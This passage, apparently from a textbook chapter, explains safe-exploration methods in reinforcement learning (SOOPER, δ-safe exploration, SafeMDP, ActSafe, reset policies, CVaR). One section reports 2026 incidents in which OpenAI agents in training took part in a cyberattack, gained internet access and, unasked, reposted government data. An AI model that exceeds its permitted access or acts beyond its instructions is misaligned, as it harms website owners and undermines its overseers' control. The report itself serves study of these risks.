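With an error budget of 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly approving a policy, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. These chances never add up to more than 5%, but later tests need stronger evidence. The full method saves data by reusing records after a refusal and by passing the error budget of successful tests on to later ones. Its guarantee limits only expected cost and assumes that the floor has not changed since the baseline recorded its log.

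### From a cautious policy to real exploration

A candidate that passes the test still contains only what the simulator could teach it. To learn more, the robot has to try things on the real floor. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy, which they call a prior policy, and let the agent depart from it while it can still afford to. Their algorithm, SOOPER, works as follows:

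1. The builder trains the prior policy in a simulator or on recorded data. It has to meet the safety limit under every model of the environment that is plausible at the start.
2. The agent learns its own model of the environment from real data. In practice, this is a group of neural networks, and their disagreement about an outcome measures the model uncertainty $\sigma$.
3. It estimates what the prior policy would cost from each state, adding a penalty proportional to $\sigma$, so that unfamiliar states look expensive.
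4. It practises in the learned model, with a bonus for visiting uncertain states. A practice run ends wherever the real agent would have to fall back on the prior policy, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. It therefore gains by finding safe plans that beat the prior policy.
5. On the real floor it follows the new policy, checks every action against the fallback rule below, and adds what it observes to its data. Then it returns to step 2.

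The fallback rule compares a sum with the safety limit $d$. The agent takes its exploratory action $a_t$ only if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i C(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^t\, Q_C(s_t,a_t) < d$$

and otherwise acts as the prior policy would. The first term is the cost so far. $Q_C(s_t,a_t)$ is the pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking $a_t$ now and following the prior policy from then on.

Suppose the cost is the number of scrapes against furniture, with a limit of five per day and no discounting. By noon the robot has two scrapes, and it considers an untried gap between two desks. Its pessimistic estimate is that trying the gap and driving cautiously afterwards will add 2.5 more scrapes. The total of 4.5 is under the limit, so the robot tries the gap. If it had already had three scrapes, the total would have been 5.5 and it would have kept to the cautious route. If the gap turns out to be wide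 enough, the estimate falls and the robot can use the gap more often.

The count of falls stays at zero until the robot has already fallen down the stairs, so the rule can rely only on the estimate to prevent a fall. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of reaching particular states to future work.

Under their assumptions, they prove that with high probability the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and that the total reward lost, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Earlier methods often explored first without regard to reward and gave guarantees only for the final policy. The assumptions include a safe prior policy, a model whose uncertainty estimates are correct, and dynamics that change smoothly, at a rate the builder knows. The smoothness assumption fits the edge of a staircase badly, because a robot can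 fall if it moves one centimetre too far.

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained a prior policy under altered dynamics, then let the agent continue learning under the "true" dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five. It also matched or beat every other method that stayed within the limit, including SAILR, another safe-exploration method with a backup policy. SOOPER kept to the limit in a task where the agent saw only small greyscale images, and in one where the prior policy was learned from two million recorded transitions.

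They also trained a physical remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The prior policy came from a simulator. After training on the real track, the car earned roughly twice the prior policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is stronger evidence than a simulated test because the exploration took place on the real car. However, there were only five training runs, and the published curves show averages. Even if every run stayed within the limit, that would support only a failure rate below 45% per run.

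### Learning to stay safe before pursuing goals

SOOPER depends on a prior policy that is safe wherever the agent may need it. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) shows what happens when the fallback policy has gaps. The paper's two-phase method assumes that the skill of staying safe often transfers to new places, just as a hiker who can keep their balance can walk on unfamiliar ground.

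In the first phase, an agent in a simulator learns a safety policy, which aims only to get back to a calm state and avoid failure. The simulator can start the agent in any situation. The agent also learns to predict a probability distribution over the number of steps it will take to get back, and how close it will come to failing on the way.

In the second phase, the safety policy stays fixed while a new policy learns from scratch to reach goals. At each step, a switching rule determines which policy acts, based on the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. In the cart-pole task, where a cart must balance a pole while moving to a target, the safety policy takes over when the predicted return exceeds 70 steps or when the agent is predicted to come too close to failure. It gives back control once the predicted return drops below 30 steps. At first the safety policy chooses most of the actions, and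 the goal policy learns from the resulting data too.

The worst cart-pole run had 27 failures in 500,000 steps of exploration, and the worst drone run had seven in a million. Some runs had none. A standard goal-learning algorithm failed far more often, but it reached about 98% of the cart-pole goals, while the safer method reached about 70%. Some goals lay near the ends of the track, where the safety policy kept the cart from going. When Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues set both thresholds to 30 steps, the cart never failed but reached very few goals.

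All the cart-pole failures at the 70 and 30 thresholds happened while the safety policy was in control, because it had taken over too late. In a typical case, the networks that predict the return disagreed strongly just before the failure, which suggests that the safety policy had practised too little in such states. The number of failures depended heavily on the first phase. One pretrained safety policy led to none in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25 in a run. Both phases took place in simulation, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when the simulator differs from the real world. A robot that learns to balance in one corridor may still be able to balance in another, but it would have to learn again where the staircase is.

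### Language models that practise with tools

Companies also train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same task, choosing each word partly at random. A grader scores the answers, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model explores by sampling different answers, and a bad answer harms nobody if it goes only to the grader.

With tools, the model can run programs and request web pages, so its exploration can affect outsiders, such as a website's owners, its other users and the people whose data the site holds. Developers run such training in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what the model's actions can reach, though these protect outsiders only as long as the isolation works.

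In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its safeguards. In a further incident on 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for the second time in three months.

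OpenAI was also reviewing what its agents had done over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes agents that went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and then, without being asked, posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI warned the agencies involved, although the incidents did not appear to expose nonpublic information. A second AP report, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026), quotes the research lab Transluce, which had found agents "using sites in unintended ways" but could not clearly attribute all of that activity to OpenAI.

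A safety cost that counted only leaks of private data would have been zero in the Securities and Exchange Commission case. Some of the activity took place during evaluation, when a model may not be learning, but the website's owner bears the consequences either way.

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its most advanced models now train on a stored copy of the web, as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. This protects website owners during training but creates a sim-to-real gap. A stored page doesn't slow down under too many requests, and nobody receives the messages a model sends through its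 contact form. A model trained only on stored pages will first encounter these effects when people use it on the live web.

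## Exploring only where there is a way back

A robot that has practised in a simulator will still reach places on the real floor that its training did not cover. One rule is that the robot should enter such a place only if it can probably get out again. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that careful people learn this way. A novice helicopter pilot stays low enough to land safely if the engine is switched off, and a skier avoids a valley that has no lift.

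### Getting home when recalled

Suppose a caretaker may call the robot back to the mailroom, its home state $s_0$, at a random time $T$. At each step the call comes with probability $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it comes after about 100 steps on average. The robot does not know the building exactly. It has a belief $b$, which gives a probability to each environment $M$ that the building might turn out to be. Moldovan and Abbeel call an exploration policy $\pi_o$ δ-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ (a policy whose purpose is to bring the agent home) for which

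$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim b}\;\mathbb{E}_{M,\pi_o}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{M,\pi_r}\big(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } s_T\big)\Big] \ge \delta$$

The constraint requires that the robot can get home with probability at least $\delta$ whenever it is called back. A higher $\delta$ means more caution. In an ergodic environment, every policy satisfies the constraint at any $\delta$, because the robot can always get home eventually. In most real environments, no useful policy satisfies it at $\delta = 1$, because some unlucky sequence of events can always break the robot.

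The definition of δ-safety covers only the robot's ability to return home, so a robot that knocks over the glassware and then drives back to the mailroom still counts as δ-safe. The builder can add other constraints, such as a deadline for getting home or a limit on the chance of leaving a chosen set of states. The definition also gives the robot a reason to stop a colleague from locking a door on its route, a conflict that a later section covers.

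### Why simpler definitions fail

Safety depends on how often the robot visits a square as well as on which squares it visits. Each direct trip past the stairwell carries about a 0.5% chance of a slide. A plan with one such trip gives the robot a 99.5% chance of being able to get home, while a plan with 100 gives it a 61% chance. Both plans use the same squares, so a list of forbidden squares, though easier to use, could not allow the first plan and rule out the second.

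Moldovan and Abbeel require one return policy that works across the robot's whole belief. It would not be enough to require that some way home exist in every environment the robot considers possible. Suppose a one-way door leads into a lobby with two further doors, one to the mailroom and the other to a flight of stairs, and the robot can't tell which is which. The weaker rule would let the robot enter, because a way home exists in either case. But any return policy has to pick a door, and it would pick the wrong one half the time.

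The remaining shortcut is to average the possible environments into one and check safety in that average environment. But averaging can completely hide a danger, such as a cliff.

In the test world, every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop off any ledge but can climb only one level at a time. It considers moving east, but its only way home would then cross a square it has not seen. One of that square's five possible heights would block the climb, so the climb is possible with probability 0.8. If the height does block the climb, every attempt will fail.

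In the averaged model, by contrast, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 regardless of earlier attempts. An agent that fails can try again, and its chance of still being stuck after five attempts is 0.03%. The averaged model therefore gives a 100% chance of getting home, when the real chance is 80%. Averaging causes this error by treating uncertainty about which model is correct as if it were independent randomness on each attempt.

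The correct definition is computationally hard to check. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Their proof converts 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a given formula, into an exploration problem. The variables determine which passages are open, and the agent considers every assignment equally likely. Once the agent has left home, it has some chance of getting back if and only if the formula has a solution. A general test for δ-safety would therefore solve every 3SAT problem.

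### The mean model with a penalty

Moldovan and Abbeel get around this by checking a stricter condition that is easy to compute. They keep the averaged model $\bar P$ but charge a penalty for every action whose result the agent is unsure of:

$$\kappa(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_b\big[\max\big(0,\; \bar P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

The penalty adds up how far the true probability of each next state could fall below the average. An exact correction would weight each shortfall by the chance of getting home from that state, and would also include the gains from probabilities above the average. The penalty instead counts every shortfall in full and ignores the gains. Because a chance of getting home lies between 0 and 1, this can make the estimate too low but never too high.

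At the cliff, an attempt to climb leads either up or nowhere. Each of these two results contributes $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, so the penalty is 0.32 per attempt. Under the averaged model, the expected number of attempts is $1/0.8 = 1.25$, which makes the total penalty $0.32 \times 1.25 = 0.4$. The method therefore estimates a 40% chance of failure when the true chance is 20%. This overestimate is cautious, but at $\delta = 0.7$ it rules out a move that satisfies the definition. More generally, if the climb is possible with probability $p$, the total penalty is $2p(1-p)/p = 2(1-p)$, which is twice the true chance of failure.

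The algorithm then solves two planning problems. In the first, it finds the return policy with the best penalised chance of reaching home from each state:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi_r}\; \mathbb{P}_{\bar P,\pi_r}\big(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } s\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\bar P,\pi_r}\Big[\sum_t \kappa(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

In the second, it looks for the best exploration policy that keeps this chance high enough:

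$$\max_{\pi_o}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R+\xi\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big((1-\gamma)\,v(s_t) - \gamma\,\kappa(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \ge \delta$$

The factor $\gamma^t(1-\gamma)$ is the probability that the recall comes at step $t$, and $\xi$ is an exploration bonus such as the one in R-max. The second problem is a constrained MDP, which standard linear programming can solve. The agent takes one step, updates its belief from what it observed, and plans again. Solutions are often random mixtures of actions. These led to aimless wandering in early trials, so the agent takes the safest action in the mixture.

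### Why the cautious rover learned more

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover that had 15,000 steps to explore a patch of Mars two kilometres long and one wide, with terrain data from a satellite. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much the rover reduced the entropy, or uncertainty, of its terrain map.

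| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The rover without a safety constraint soon drove into a crater and stayed there, so it spent nearly all its steps where there was little left to learn. The rover at $\delta = 0.98$ learned more than twice as much because it kept moving. A rover with a constraint of 0.98 that used only the averaged model did as badly as the one with no constraint. In smaller random grids, safe exploration also uncovered a larger share of the map than ordinary exploration did.

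Among the cautious rovers, the least cautious, at 0.70, learned the most because it had more routes to choose from. This is a weak argument for choosing 0.70, because the paper gives only one figure per level, from one patch of ground. Those figures cannot show how often a rover at that level would end up stranded, which would matter more than the map for a mission with a single rover.

### Certifying ground before driving on it

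The Mars method's assessment of unvisited ground is only as good as the belief it uses. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) makes that assessment part of the algorithm, SafeMDP. SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but does not know a safety feature $g(s)$, a number that must stay at or above a threshold $h$ in every state the agent visits.

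For the delivery robot, let $g$ be the grip of the floor on a scale from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.2. The robot takes noisy measurements of grip where it stands. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, turns these measurements into an estimate $\mu_t(s)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_t(s)$ for every square, including those the robot has never visited. The uncertainty is small near a measurement and grows with distance. The robot then computes a confidence interval, $\mu_t(s) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t(s)$, and uses its lower end $l_t(s)$ as the pessimistic value.

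SafeMDP also assumes Lipschitz continuity, meaning that $g$ cannot change by more than $L$ per metre. A new square $s$ passes the safety test if some square $s'$ that the agent has already certified satisfies

$$l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. Suppose the lower bound on grip at $s'$ is 0.8 and grip can change by at most 0.3 per metre. Then the robot can certify everything within $(0.8-0.2)/0.3 = 2$ metres. If it drives to the edge of that circle and finds a lower bound of 0.5, it can certify one more metre. As the grip approaches the threshold the steps get shorter, until the robot stops.

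A square joins the certified set only if it passes the safety test and the agent can reach it in one step from the old set and return to the old set through squares that also pass. A patch of floor with excellent grip at the bottom of a ledge is left out, because the robot could drop down to it but not climb back.

The algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. It updates the confidence intervals and the certified set.
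2. It finds the certified squares where a good measurement would allow it to certify new ground.
3. It picks the most uncertain of these, drives there by the shortest certified route and measures.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never falls below the threshold, and that after finitely many measurements it has certified everything it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. (Here $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, so a lower value means more caution.)

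In a simulation, SafeMDP guided a rover through a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a crater in one corner and a steep hill in another. After 525 measurements, the rover had explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach. A version that checked only slopes soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. Another checked only for a way back and drove over the rim of the crater, because its map of possible moves was drawn as if the terrain were flat. A third version, without step 2, measured wherever it was most uncertain. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

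The proof does not cover these runs, because the experiment set $\beta_t$ to 2. For a failure probability of 5%, the theorem's formula puts it above 200,000 by the last measurement. The intervals would then have been more than 300 times as wide, and the rover would probably never have left its starting area. Turchetta and colleagues explain that they chose 2 to aim for safety in each decision, not over the whole run, and that the Mars experiments of 2012 did the same. Risk can therefore build up over a long mission. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to the terrain, which is harder before a rover has driven there.

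The choice of safety feature matters as much as the algorithm. Floor height is a poor feature for the delivery robot, because it changes abruptly at the top of the stairs. Distance to the nearest edge is much better, since it cannot change by more than one metre per metre driven. But the robot then needs a sensor that detects edges from a distance.

### Chance in the moves and the cost of computing

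SafeMDP assumes that a move always leads where the agent expects. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) drops this assumption. It checks that the agent can get back to the current safe set even though chance affects its moves. It also checks the outward trip separately, because an agent heading for a safe square may slide onto an unsafe one.

Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulates, because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. A new measurement changes only the averages within a fixed distance $\lambda$, so each update takes constant time. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, still assumes that every move has a known,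 certain outcome, and it needs a set of safe starting states and a known $L$. It explores first for safety and then for reward. They prove that it stays above the threshold throughout with high probability and ends with a near-optimal policy.

Averaging over a distance $\lambda$ can introduce an error of up to $L\lambda$, which no amount of data removes. This limits how close to optimal the policy is guaranteed to be. With the settings in the paper's tests, $L\lambda$ is 0.08, and the theorem cannot guarantee a gap smaller than 0.16 reward per step from the best safe policy.

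On Martian terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing with no violations, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Murali and colleagues also report nearly three times as many certified states, 1,979 against 674, but that comparison is hard to interpret because the 40-by-40 grid they describe has only 1,600 cells. The algorithm is also more conservative and needs more steps to certify the same ground. That tradeoff suits a rover with a weak processor, but for a delivery robot, an extra step is a bigger drawback than an extra second of computing.

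### Certified policies instead of certified squares

A walking robot or a racing car has too many possible states to certify one by one. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, certify whole policies. The agent learns a model of the dynamics along with its uncertainty, and keeps a set $\mathcal{M}_n$ of all the models that still fit the data after $n$ episodes. In the practical version of the algorithm, a policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within the limit $d$ under the worst of them:

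$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_C(\pi, f) \le d$$

As data rules out models, the worst case improves and more policies qualify as safe. An agent that only pursues reward may never collect the data needed for this. For example, a robot that starts with the detour as its only safe policy earns a steady reward there and learns nothing about the floor by the stairwell. ActSafe therefore begins with a fixed number of episodes in which it runs the safe policies whose outcomes are most uncertain, and then pursues reward. Wendl and colleagues object that this uses real experience on a policy unrelated to the task.

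ActSafe assumes smooth dynamics and costs, Gaussian noise and at least one policy known to be safe. Under these assumptions, As and colleagues prove that with high probability the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also bound the number of episodes the agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on the average model violated the constraint. ActSafe earned less reward than the unsafe versions.

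Finding the worst model in $\mathcal{M}_n$ is itself intractable, and ActSafe approximates it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw $M$ random models instead and require the policy to stay within a slightly tighter limit in each of them. The proof needs at least one of the samples to lie close to the truth. If a single sample does so with probability $q$, then the chance that none does is $(1-q)^M$, and keeping this below $\delta$ requires

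$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-q)}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, that means 299 models when $q = 0.01$ and about three million when $q$ is one in a million. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and find that far fewer samples work in practice.

Their method requires each policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty, instead of adding an exploration bonus to the reward. The requirement changes nothing if the policy that earns the most reward already meets it. When no safe policy can meet it any more, there is little left to learn and the algorithm stops. On the pendulum, this method found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

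With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit. The proof of near-optimality covers only policies that the agent can reach from its starting set through a continuous series of safe policies. For example, if driving past an obstacle is safe at low and very high speeds but not in between, an agent that starts slow will never find the fast policy.

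Vignola and colleagues also trained a physical race car on a task like that of Wendl and colleagues, starting from recorded trajectories. The car earned more reward than its starting policy did and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. A version that checked only the average prediction incurred higher costs, so the error from the cliff example also occurred on real hardware. Three training runs without a violation support only a failure rate below 63% per run, and the proof does not cover the ensemble of neural networks that the car used.

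Neither method requires the agent to keep a way back. A person has to return the car to its starting position before each episode, and Vignola and colleagues describe these manual resets as an unsolved problem. Both methods also limit only expected cost, so rare disasters can still happen within the limit.

### What happens without a safe start or smoothness

All the certified sets above grow outward from something the builder already knows to be safe. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, explain why these sets also need smoothness. Their agent keeps a list of possible next states for every state and action. A set of state–action pairs is a "feasible zone" if it contains no violations and every possible next state leaves the agent with an action inside the zone. The agent can then stay safe forever, but it may be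 unable to return to where it started, like a robot locked permanently in an empty office.

The agent can collect data only inside the zone. To enlarge it, the agent has to rule out some bad result of an action outside the zone. Data from inside can do that only if similar states and actions have similar results. Without such continuity, the zone can never grow beyond what the agent's initial knowledge supports.

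Yang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, which alternates between computing the largest feasible zone under the current lists of possible next states and using data from that zone to shorten the lists. It deletes a possible next state if the agent has observed a different outcome, or if that state would be too abrupt a change from the outcomes observed. The agent has reached an equilibrium when neither step changes anything. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks. Deleting every state that the data rules out is NP-hard, so in practice the algorithm deletes only those that a simpler test rules out.

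Their experiments show what happens when an assumption fails. In one task, the agent pushes an object along a line and must keep its position and speed within bounds. The true limit on how fast the dynamics change is 1.73. Given that value and exact knowledge of a small region around the resting point, the algorithm found the entire largest safe zone in eight rounds. Without knowledge of that region, it found 0.04% of the zone. With an assumed limit of 1.90, it still found the entire zone, but at 2.00 it found only 1.08%.

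None of these runs had a violation, so a missing safe start or an overly cautious smoothness limit shows up as an agent that stops exploring almost at once. Counting accidents would not reveal this problem, so an operator also has to track how much the certified set grows.

If the assumed limit is too low, the agent certifies unsafe ground as safe. Suppose the builder tells the robot that grip changes by at most 0.3 per metre, but a freshly polished patch begins half a metre away. The robot certifies the patch using that limit, drives onto it, and may fall before there is any other sign of the error. Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate and lowering it until the agent begins to explore, without going below the true value. The usable range was narrow in their example, where exploration started somewhere between 2.00 and 1.90 and the certificates could not be trusted below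 1.73. Recorded data can show that a limit is too low if the data includes a steeper change, but it cannot prove that a limit is high enough, because the steepest place may be one that nobody has visited.

Even with a correct limit, the algorithm may not find the whole safe zone. On a pendulum task, it found about 52% of the largest safe zone. On a unicycle task, it found 96% without any exactly known region, because positions far from the obstacle and facing away from it were safe under every possibility on the initial list. In all of these tests, a run could begin in any state, which a robot in a building could not arrange on its own.

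A safe start is harder to obtain with neural networks, because a network with random initial weights has no information about which policies are safe. When As and colleagues moved from Gaussian processes to networks that learn from camera images, they gave every method 200,000 warm-up steps in which violations did not count. After that, ActSafe violated the limit far less than competing methods. They describe the warm-up as data collection in a controlled or supervised setting. For a robot that can break something irreplaceable, those 200,000 steps are the dangerous part, so the builder has to run them in a simulator or replace them with recorded data.

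### Learning the way back

An agent can also learn its return policy from experience, without a smoothness limit or a certified start. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, then a return policy, which they call the reset policy, brings the agent back to where it began. The reset policy also learns a value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in state $s$. If it receives a reward of 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this value estimates the probability of getting back after taking that action.

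That estimate acts as a gate. Before the forward policy's action goes ahead, the agent checks whether

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

If the robot estimates that its chance of getting back after an action is below a threshold, $Q_{\min}$, it cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. With $Q_{\min} = 0.4$, a robot that estimates a 30% chance of getting back out of a narrow gap turns around before entering it. As the reset policy improves, these estimates rise and the robot may go further. If the robot fails to get back in several consecutive attempts, it asks a person for a manual reset.

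In a small grid, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulated task where an arm can push a puck out of its own reach, the agent eventually matched the reward of standard training with half the manual resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with standard training. It also earned more reward because it spent less time at the bottom of the cliff, which, as on Mars, left more time for learning.

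The agent combines estimates from a group of networks. With a single network, the agent failed the puck task and still needed many manual resets. In the grid, cancelling an action whenever any one network gave a pessimistic estimate stopped all exploration at higher thresholds. On the larger tasks, the rule for combining estimates made little difference.

The main limitation, which Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, is that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset, so the robot would have to go down some staircase at least once. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether someone has to pick up a puck or replace a broken glass. It therefore suits environments where mistakes are harmful but tolerable. All of its tests were in simulation.

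Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, learn a measure of irreversibility without training any return policy. They fit a function $h(s)$ that increases, on average, as time passes. States that tend to come later, such as those with more broken vases, get higher values. The agent then subtracts a penalty from its reward whenever a step raises the function:

$$\hat R_t = R_t - w\,\max\big(0,\; h(s_t) - h(s_{t-1})\big)$$

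where $w$ sets the size of the penalty. Steps that the agent can easily reverse leave $h$ unchanged on average and cost nothing, while breaking 100 vases costs about 100 times as much as breaking one.

The function depends on the behaviour it is learned from. If it is learned from records of a skilled restorer, broken vases come before whole ones, and the agent is penalised for repairing them. Rahaman and colleagues therefore learn from random actions, which rarely repair anything. Even then, two states can have the same value with no path between them, so a difference of zero does not prove that the agent can get back. The random policy also has to break some vases for the function to reflect that they stay broken.

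## Risk-averse planning when outcomes and dynamics are uncertain

Even on certified ground, the robot still has to choose a plan, and one plan can end in many ways. On the polished floor, the robot fell on 22% of days even though every probability was known, because it maximised an average. Risk-averse planning takes into account a plan's bad possible outcomes as well as its average. The builder has to specify which bad outcomes count and how much weight to give them.

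### Four criteria and one choice

Suppose the robot can reach another building by two routes. Route A crosses a footbridge and gives a total reward of 10 with probability 0.95 and −50 otherwise. Route B avoids the bridge and always gives 6. Route A has a higher mean reward, 7, so a robot that maximises the mean takes the bridge despite its variance of 171.

The oldest alternatives keep the mean and correct it. Write $Z$ for the total reward. A variance penalty scores a plan by

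$$\mathbb{E}[Z] - c\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$$

With $c = 0.01$, route A scores 5.29 and the robot takes B. With $c = 0.005$, A scores 6.15 and the robot takes A. The builder can't determine the right $c$ from the task. The variance penalty also counts unexpectedly good outcomes as risk. A route that yields 6 on most trips and 66 on one trip in 20 never does worse than B, yet with $c = 0.02$ it scores 5.58 and the robot rejects it. The penalty suits tasks where a deviation in either direction is a nuisance, such as deliveries that other people have to plan around.

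According to *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Howard and Matheson were the first to study risk-sensitive MDPs, in 1972. They used exponential utility, which scores a plan by

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta Z}\right]$$

Large losses dominate this average because $e^{-\beta Z}$ grows steeply as $Z$ falls. The average suits a builder who can say how much worse one big loss is than several small ones. The right $\beta$ depends on the units of reward, so a builder who doubles every reward must halve $\beta$.

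Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average total reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. The general formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{y}\left\{\, y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, y - Z)\big]\right\}$$

The worst 10% of trips on route A are the 5% that end at −50 and another 5% that end at 10, so the CVaR is −20. The builder picks the fraction $\alpha$ of runs to consider, such as the worst 1 in 20, and that fraction means the same thing whatever units the outcomes are measured in. The choice of route is also stable in this example, since the robot takes B at every $\alpha$ below 75%.

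Value at risk, a related measure, is only the boundary of the tail. For route A at the 10% level it is 10, because the loss lies beyond that boundary. A robot that maximised value at risk would take the bridge, even if the loss were −5,000.

The robust MDP replaces probabilities over models with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of models and plans for the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

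It suits a builder who knows the bounds on a quantity but not the probabilities, for example that a parcel weighs between one and ten kilograms. The answer depends on the set of values considered possible, as the table shows.

| Criterion | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6 | A |
| Variance penalty, $c = 0.005$ | 6.15 | 6 | A |
| Variance penalty, $c = 0.01$ | 5.29 | 6 | B |
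| Exponential utility, $\beta = 0.005$ | 6.53 | 6 | A |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = 0.01$ | 5.97 | 6 | B |
| CVaR over the worst 10% | −20 | 6 | B |
| Robust, failure chance at most 6% | 6.4 | 6 | A |
| Robust, failure chance at most 10% | 4 | 6 | B |
| Worst possible outcome | −50 | 6 | B |

### Chance and model uncertainty over many trips

A stated chance of failure can mean two things, which imply different risks over repeated trips. Suppose the robot crosses the bridge 100 times. If each crossing fails independently with probability 1%, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If instead the robot believes there is a 1% chance that the bridge is permanently broken, and otherwise sound, the chance of at least one failure is 1%.

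Nobody could tell these cases apart on a single crossing. If a caretaker puts the robot back on its wheels after each failure, the two cases also have the same expected cost over 100 crossings, as the two vase-breaking robots do.

One look at the bridge, or one safe crossing, settles the second case but not the first.

A planner that averages its possible models into one treats the second case as if it were the first, which is the error Moldovan and Abbeel found at the cliff. The planner then overestimates the chance of at least one failure, at 63% instead of 1%, and underestimates the chance that every crossing fails, at practically zero instead of 1%.

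### CVaR as protection against model errors

The builder might expect to need one criterion for bad luck and another for a faulty model. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that CVaR covers both, within limits. Imagine an adversary who can multiply the probability of each transition by some factor $\delta_t$, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1 and the factors along any path satisfy

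$$\delta_1\,\delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The expected total reward under the worst such adversary equals the CVaR at level $\alpha$. On route A with $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can make the failure ten times as likely, raising its probability from 5% to 50%. The expected reward is then $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 50 = -20$, the same as before. A plan that does well on its worst 10% of outcomes therefore also does well on average if the model's probabilities for bad outcomes are too low by a factor of up to ten.

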